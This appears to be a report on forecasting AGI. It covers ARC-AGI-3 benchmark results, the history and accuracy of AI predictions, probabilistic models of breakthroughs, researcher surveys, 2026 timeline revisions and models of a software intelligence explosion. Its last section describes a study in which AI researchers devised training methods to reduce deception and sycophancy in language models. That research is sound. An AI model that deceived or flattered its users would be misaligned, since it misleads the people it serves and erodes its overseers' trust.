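| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9 per cent |

The first two scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the others from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. (ARC Prize is the organisation that runs the tests.)

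Much of the difficulty was in the software around the models. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Existing Claude models scored about 99 per cent on the public games when Zeng and colleagues had them write each game's rules as a program, test it and plan with it. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent with its own agent system. Results on the public games are weaker evidence, because developers can study those games while designing their software.

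Better software can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard set-up. We can't tell from these scores how much of that gain came from more computing power and how much from better training. Still, stronger models and good engineering were enough to beat ARC-AGI-3 within six months, apparently without a new principle of learning.

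GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of game levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. ARC Prize doesn't regard the model as AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

### Learning from few examples and on the job

A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in thirty years. Patel and Han write that the largest models are trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least several hundred thousand times as much. The comparison isn't exact, because people also learn from what they see and do.

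It is unclear whether models now learn more from each training example. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suggests that companies have mostly given models broader and better data, and have made little clear progress on this. Ho and colleagues' study can't settle the question because its method doesn't distinguish better data from better use of data. Patel and Han's experiment points towards better data, at least for small models.

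Models do much better with examples they encounter while working. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games using about half as many actions per level as the median person. Nobody had trained it on those games, so by that measure it learned from less experience than people did. It could do this only after training on a vast amount of other material, but an adult also brings years of experience to a new game. For short tasks with clear rules, a mixture of scale, reinforcement learning and better memory has closed the gap between models and people in learning from few examples.

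A model's parameters don't change when it learns in this way. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, which scored 75.56 per cent, records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files that it can consult later. When the AAAI panel listed what AI lacked, it seemed possible to engineer a substitute for continuous learning. These files are that substitute, and they work well in games that take a few hours.

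It is less clear that notes can replace months of experience in a job. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were close to learning such things at work, as people do.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company can copy a trained model millions of times. It may be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately, even if every copy could. The argument is stronger for knowledge that only one employer has, such as why a team abandoned an earlier design or which customer needs careful handling. No supplier can build a practice environment for all such knowledge in advance. Neither scaling nor a new method has solved this problem yet, and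 a test made of short games can't show whether better notes will be enough.

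## How well breakthroughs in AI can be predicted

Critics say AI's slow history shows that nobody can predict when the ideas it needs will come. The long neglect of neural networks showed that forecasters can't tell which idea will succeed. But they might still be able to predict progress if they know how often useful ideas arrive, or if they find a trend that keeps rising whichever ideas succeed.

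### The early forecasts

The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. Good thought it more likely than not that his ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000.

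The deadlines for two later forecasts have not yet passed. Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same sort of claim for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated forever, but Vinge's range ends in 2030. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, by 2029. Both forecasts relied heavily on hardware trends, and both dates look much more plausible in 2026 than Simon's did in 1981, four years before his deadline.

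However, famous predictions are a biased sample. In a survey of computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, most respondents thought human-level AI was more than forty years away, and they were right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons why published forecasts are too early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

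### Armstrong and Sotala's database

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the standard study of past AI predictions, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. The dates hardly agreed, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

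The study became known for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. This finding was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data contain no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. That column put 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, exactly the numbers they reported for experts and non-experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error, and Armstrong later regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

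| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Everyone else | 13 per cent | 50 per cent |

The groups differ, although some contain few predictions. People who work on AGI expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do, perhaps because people who think it is far off choose to work on something else. We can't tell from the table which group is more accurate, because AGI had not yet arrived and the predictions couldn't be compared with an actual date.

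Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions had already failed and that these looked much like the rest. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012, which excluded the cautious ones.

Armstrong and Sotala also made a more general argument that doesn't depend on the database. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AGI gets no such feedback. They also distinguished "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Even the predicted release dates of video games, which involve plenty of creative work, are not usually ridiculous. As an example of insight, they used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers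 from 1859, and asked how anyone could estimate when it would be proved.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the proof came in November 2026, with help from AI. Armstrong and Sotala were right that mathematicians had no way to predict when it would come. But AI systems produced many proofs in the same few months, so by then a forecaster following AI's general ability in mathematics had some reason to expect solutions to famous problems, without knowing which would be solved next.

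### Sudden jumps in other technologies

If breakthroughs regularly disrupt trends, we should see this in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such disruptions in 38 trends. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. After five years, we would expect it to be 610. If a new machine reaches 800 instead, it is 190 units ahead, or 95 years early.

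AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years early, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. That share is an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. A follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its rough guess is that about four would meet AI Impacts' standard, though even this might be too high.

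Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events one by one. Two of them fit the critics' picture of a breakthrough very well:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on newly discovered physics, and on a huge increase in spending.
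- **Superconductors.** These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected class of materials, and a year later one of them worked at over 90 degrees.

Other jumps needed no new idea. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer wanted to build one that size, and it lost money for years. People could have foreseen still other jumps by watching a different trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to fly it nonstop. That happened in 1919, at about four times the speed of the best liner. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. A rocket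 has to be extremely fast to reach another continent, so anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted a jump in how quickly a weapon could cross the ocean.

Progress in AI was smooth in the study. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. The error rate in the ImageNet competition made no such jump when AlexNet won, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years from which to estimate the trend. An important new method may therefore be barely visible on a graph of performance. This helps forecasters somewhat, because they can extrapolate the graph without knowing what the next method will be. But to forecast AGI this way, they would need a graph that shows the distance to it, which nobody has.

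### If breakthroughs arrive at random

Suppose the critics are right that ideas arrive at random. We can still calculate what to expect. If λ is the average number of breakthroughs a year, the chance that at least *k* of them arrive within *t* years is

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

For a period of ten years, this gives:

| Average rate | At least one | At least two | At least three |
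|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 63 per cent | 26 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 0.3 a year | 95 per cent | 80 per cent | 58 per cent |

Predictions of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how many breakthroughs it still needs. If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, someone who thinks AGI needs one more should expect it within ten years, but someone who thinks it needs three should consider that very unlikely.

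Armstrong and Sotala noted that prediction would be easier if any one of several insights could lead to AGI, but that we would need good grounds to assume this. For example, if any one of three ideas would be enough, and each is discovered at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of getting at least one within ten years is 95 per cent.

The rate of breakthroughs probably changes with the amount of research. If it starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every five years because the field keeps growing, the chance of at least three breakthroughs in ten years is 37 per cent, compared with 8 per cent at a constant rate. But if ideas get harder to find at the same pace, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, the extra researchers only keep the rate constant.

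The historical record gives only a very rough estimate of how often breakthroughs happen. If AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models all count, there have been three in about 14 years, or 0.2 a year. With so few events, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.04 to 0.6 a year, and the chance of at least three more within ten years ranges from 1 to 95 per cent. It is also doubtful whether AlexNet should count, since it owed so much to faster chips and more data.

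If breakthroughs arrive at random, the date of any one is hard to predict, but the total wait is easier to predict when AGI needs many smaller ideas. If it needs one idea, and such ideas arrive at an average rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is ten years, and the middle 80 per cent of possible waits run from 1 to 23 years. If it needs ten ideas that arrive at an average rate of one a year, the average wait is still ten years, but the range narrows to between 6 and 14. Kurzweil's comparison with gas molecules relies on the same effect.

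The model may also explain the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. When events arrive at random but at a constant average rate, the expected wait for the next one stays the same no matter how long people have already waited. A forecaster who correctly expects an average wait of twenty years will say "twenty years" every year until the idea arrives. Wishful thinking could have produced the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found, but honest forecasts of a random event would produce much the same pattern.

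### What can be learned from past failure

In practice nobody knows the rate, but decades without AGI are some evidence that it is low. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson calculated how strong that evidence is. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not yet arrived. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

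Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure makes a high chance less likely. Applied to AI up to the end of 2020, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the very first year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore let the first-year chance vary. If it is 1 in *X*, and *n* years have already failed, his favoured version of the rule comes to

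chance of AGI in the next *m* years = *m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

The table applies this to a 16-year period, first with no failures and then after 64, the number as of the end of 2020.

| Chance in the first year | Next 16 years, no failures yet | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 14 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
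| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

Sixty-four years of failure should greatly change the mind of someone who thought AGI might be easy, but hardly affect someone who always expected it to take centuries. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a very low probability of AGI by 2036. Critics who put that probability below about 5 per cent must have a reason besides the slow progress so far, such as having expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

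Davidson's central choice for the chance of AGI in the first year was 1 in 300. He based it on comparisons with other cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and he admitted that choosing comparisons is very subjective. Counting each year as a trial gave a central estimate of 4 per cent for AGI by 2036. The estimate rises to 8 per cent if each trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of AI research done, and to 15 per cent if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing used for the largest systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so many trials would fall before 2036. Averaging the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, he got 8 per cent, and thought anything from 1 to 18 per cent was plausible.

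Davidson deliberately excluded what AI systems can do from these figures, so they are only a starting point. He also assumed that spending on computation would reach just 1 billion dollars by 2036, which now looks far too low.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of researchers come from AI Impacts, which contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked about the timing of AGI in two ways. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about the full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation.

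The two questions produced very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the 2023 medians as 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts asked what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. Most respondents evidently did not have a settled view that let them answer both questions consistently.

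The forecasts also changed a great deal between the 2022 survey and the next one, which AI Impacts says came only fourteen months later. The median date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. Some of the shift may come from asking different people, since the number of respondents rose from about 700 to 2,778 and the number of conferences from two to six. But ChatGPT had also appeared between the surveys, and respondents had probably learned something from it.

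Even the medians depend partly on how the analyst calculates them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2035. The analyst must then fit a full curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports on a newer survey, from December 2024, of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had also underestimated the pace, giving such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. This is unusually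 good evidence about forecasting, because the event was well defined and has now happened. The AAAI survey, in which most respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, is harder to check because it asked for no date.

### Short-range forecasts

Forecasters have recently been too slow even over a year or two. Todd took part in a forecasting panel in August 2025 and later compared its predictions with what happened:

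- Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.
- Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026. The figure was 100 billion by July.

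By Todd's account, the superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. Todd attributes his own misses largely to being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Forecasters who rely on a trend therefore also need to know when it has changed.

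### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its estimates both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, the year its writers thought most likely in April 2025, although their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo said that AGI would come around 2030. The following spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

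In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and said that better evidence had made the forecasters "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they had changed their minds. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

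The main reason was an estimate by METR, which implied that progress at Anthropic was already about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even under the group's most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent. METR's estimate is rough, but a surprise of this size should reduce confidence in the model behind the forecast. Someone who had been 90 per cent sure that the model was roughly right, and who thought the result would have a 40 per cent chance if it was wrong, should now be only 47 per cent sure. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion, yet one of their new estimates comes from the same model, restricted to the cases that fit the new evidence.

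Hassabis has also shortened his forecast. He now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In May he had allowed for about four. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, said in November that "minimal AGI" had a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, provisionally 65 per cent. Legg's estimate has barely moved since 2011, before AlexNet, when he was already predicting human-level AI for around 2028. If he is right, it will be good evidence that a forecaster could predict AGI without knowing which ideas would produce it. It won't be conclusive, though, because with 95 predictions spread over more than a century, somebody was likely to be close whatever the date.

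Sarma and colleagues regard the general shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. These methods are less independent than they look, since forecasters see the same new systems and read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues also note that no AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, so nobody's accuracy can be checked against them.

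Forecasters should sometimes revise their forecasts when they see new evidence. But if they use evidence well, they can't predict the direction of their next revision, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. Researchers' dates and the panel's short-range predictions have mostly underestimated the speed of progress, which suggests that people reacted too little to what they saw. Kokotajlo's estimates moved later and then earlier, which looks more like real uncertainty. A date that can move by two years within a few months is not reliable to within a year or two, however confident its author claims to be.

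The newest forecasts also leave open the critics' main question, which is whether AGI needs new ideas. Lifland and colleagues extend measured trends, such as how much AI speeds up engineers' work and how many research tasks it can do. Armstrong and Sotala would call this a forecast of "grind", meaning progress through more of the same work. It is a good forecast if AGI needs only grind, or if AI itself can supply any missing ideas.

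## Whether AI can make the remaining breakthroughs itself

Even if AGI or superintelligence requires ideas that nobody has had yet, people may not have to find them. A company could set thousands of copies of an AI system to work on the problem. If the systems become good at research before the breakthrough is made, the need for it might cause much less delay than AI's history suggests.

### When software is the last obstacle

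In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if critics such as Lanier were right about software. They began with the common forecast that human-level AI would arrive within about two decades after hardware as powerful as a brain became cheap.

Sandberg summarised their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. They suspected that much of the research has to happen in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because researchers must see the results of one experiment before designing the next.

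The effects of human-level AI would then depend on whether hardware or software came last. If it was hardware, the first such AI would need one of the largest computers anyone could afford, so nobody could run many copies of it. The intelligence explosion would at first go no faster than hardware improved. If it was software, computers would have kept improving while researchers looked for the missing idea. Once they found it, they could immediately run many copies of the AI, or a much faster or larger version. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang" and concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect the singularity to come late but very suddenly.

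The overhang could be enormous. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued through a ten-year wait for an idea, developers would have about a million times as much computing power as at the start.

Modern AI would probably start with an overhang even without the wait, because training a system takes far more computing power than running it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a company that can train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards on the same computing power. Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case, in which the first human-level AI uses all the available hardware, therefore looks less likely than it did in 2010. The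 main uncertainty is how much those copies could improve the next system.

### Eth and Davidson's model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this with a simple model in their Forethought report. The model starts when AI can do all the work of AI research and assumes the amount of hardware stays fixed from then on. Better software lets the same hardware do more research, which speeds up progress. But progress also gets harder because the easiest improvements come first.

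The outcome depends on a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Software has "doubled" when the same hardware can do twice as much intellectual work. We can use *r* to work out whether progress speeds up:

1. Let *S* be the level of software and *R* the total research done so far. If *S* doubles *r* times whenever *R* doubles, then *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*.
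2. To double *S*, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. AI does the research, so every doubling of *S* also doubles the speed of research.
4. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, software grows exponentially. The difference between these cases is small at first but soon becomes very large, as the table shows when the first doubling takes a month.

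| Total improvement in software | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-fold (6 doublings) | 9.7 months | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| 4,096-fold (12 doublings) | 3.1 years | 1 year | 6.9 months |
| 17-million-fold (24 doublings) | 28 years | 2 years | 8.6 months |

With *r* at 1.2, software improvement in the model becomes infinite after 9.2 months. That can't happen in reality, and Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits. But even with *r* at 0.8, software would improve more than 64-fold in the first year.

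Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research had grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson raised their overall figure to between 1 and 4 because these studies leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had been getting more computing power every year while the past gains were made.

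At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long. The evidence therefore fits either outcome, although Eth and Davidson thought an explosion "at least decently likely".

The correction for fixed hardware may need to be larger, because the transformer's advantage grew as companies used more computing power. Researchers with fixed hardware would not get that kind of growing benefit.

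The model also leaves out breakthroughs in the strict sense. It assumes that research always produces results at a predictable rate, whereas the critics think progress can stop until somebody has the right idea. And it doesn't explain how AI becomes able to do all AI research in the first place. If that step needs a breakthrough, people will have to make it, perhaps with help from AI systems that can do only part of the work.

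### More's objection about faster thinking

In 1998, the philosopher Max More objected that human-level AI need not lead quickly to superintelligence. He pointed out that human-level minds already exist, and human scientists have not built anything more intelligent. An AI might think faster than a person, but a community of people can do the same by dividing up the work. He thought faster thinking would not make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. A very fast mind would also have to wait for experiments and for slower colleagues. He expected a surge of progress that might take years, decades or even centuries to produce enormous gains in intelligence.

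Shulman and Sandberg's point that some research has to happen in sequence weakens one part of this objection. Even if 10,000 people couldn't do ten years' work in one year by dividing it up, 1,000 AI researchers that thought ten times as fast as people could do ten years of thinking in that time, in the right order. People have also had better ideas about intelligence by thinking for longer. Ordinary human minds came up with backpropagation and the transformer, so a faster mind of the same quality should find such ideas sooner.

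More's point about experiments is harder to answer, because training a neural network takes just as long when the researcher is an AI. He also assumed that AI would think about as well as a person. If AI systems turn out to be fast but poor at finding new ideas, running more of them could mostly produce more bad ideas.

### Thorstad's objection about diminishing returns

Hanson made a different objection in the same 1998 discussion. He said some people imagine an intelligence explosion in which an engineer makes itself 1 per cent smarter, which makes the next 1 per cent easier, and so on. This works only if the task stays equally hard. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, he noted, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the designs had become harder too.

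The philosopher David Thorstad develops this into a case against the whole idea of a singularity in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the remaining ones are warier and swim deeper. His examples include the decline in drug discovery and the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law. In farming, rich countries raised their research spending by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields then grew 15 per cent more slowly.

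Thorstad also thinks people underestimate how much growth a singularity needs. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In most models of an intelligence explosion, the growth rate itself therefore keeps rising until intelligence becomes infinite at a particular date. A famous 1960 paper fitted such a curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed, and demographers now expect a peak of around 11 billion. Thorstad thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it.

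Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion by themselves, since Eth and Davidson's model includes them. Whether they are steep enough to stop one depends on *r*. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore went with about five doublings of density, which makes *r* about 5, even though research was becoming much less productive. Eth and Davidson also report about 5 for AI chips.

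The argument about sustained growth is stronger. An *r* above 1 today doesn't show that *r* will stay above 1 while software improves a millionfold, and nobody has data from that far ahead. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero, but argue that the limit is probably well above human level, partly because training a human-level system would take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that growth of this kind is a strong assumption. They expect it to level off in any finite system, but consider the point at which it would do so unknown.

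### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas, and the tests compete with other uses for scarce chips. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent thinking and programming, and half waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project would be only twice as fast. If waiting instead took up a tenth of the time, the project would be ten times as fast. A million AI researchers might therefore achieve little more than a thousand with the same number of chips.

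Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments each year. Researchers can test an idea on a small model and estimate how it would work in a large one, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI researchers could also check their designs more carefully, choose more informative experiments and stop the bad ones early. Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, need little computing to test.

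These replies help, but the history of scaling suggests they have limits. Careful small experiments might have shown how valuable the transformer would become, because its lead over earlier networks grew with size even among small models. Reasoning training would have been harder to discover that way, since it works only with a fairly capable model.

Training time is a related obstacle, because a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a new method makes training 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model better. Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A later Forethought article, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concludes that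 there is a good chance that limited computing power wouldn't slow an explosion until its late stages.

### AI's mathematical results in 2026

The best evidence that AI can solve problems that people could not comes from mathematics. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published on 8 September, proves that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

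Other results soon followed. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by brute force, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written in a form a computer can check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

It is less clear how new the ideas were. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had also relied heavily on AI, released a proof that infinite speeds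 can arise even without an outside force, as Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

If Buckmaster is right, the agents did an enormous amount of difficult work, but an important part of the approach came from elsewhere. If OpenAI is right, its agents found the approach independently, at about the same time as two mathematicians who were also using AI. That would be much better evidence that AI can have the necessary ideas. It would also suggest that the approach was within reach of existing mathematics, as ideas often are when two groups find them at once. The agents didn't have to invent a completely new branch of mathematics in either case.

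OpenAI's next release gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds. In October, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

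This matters for the claim that nobody can schedule breakthroughs. Moravec had said that luck in research depends on having enough lottery tickets, and AI makes it much easier to make many attempts. Nobody could have predicted which of the 4,000 problems the model would solve, but after trying a few hundred, OpenAI could have predicted roughly how many it would solve. If several different ideas could each lead to AGI, a large number of AI researchers might find one of them on a fairly predictable schedule. If only one idea would work, having many AI researchers would do less to make the timing predictable, though they could still find it sooner.

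Mathematics is an unusually good subject for this approach, because a computer can check a proof and reject thousands of bad ones with very little computation. AI research is sometimes similar. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. But testing whether a new training method works in a large model requires training one.

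### AI systems as AI researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on the real research problem of reducing bad behaviour in language models. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. The copies shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

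The best methods reduced all ten problems, and they also worked on a test the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had suggested ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting them with a human idea didn't improve their results.

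Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison fairly reflects what companies could do with cheap AI researchers, but it doesn't show that a typical AI idea was better than a typical human one.

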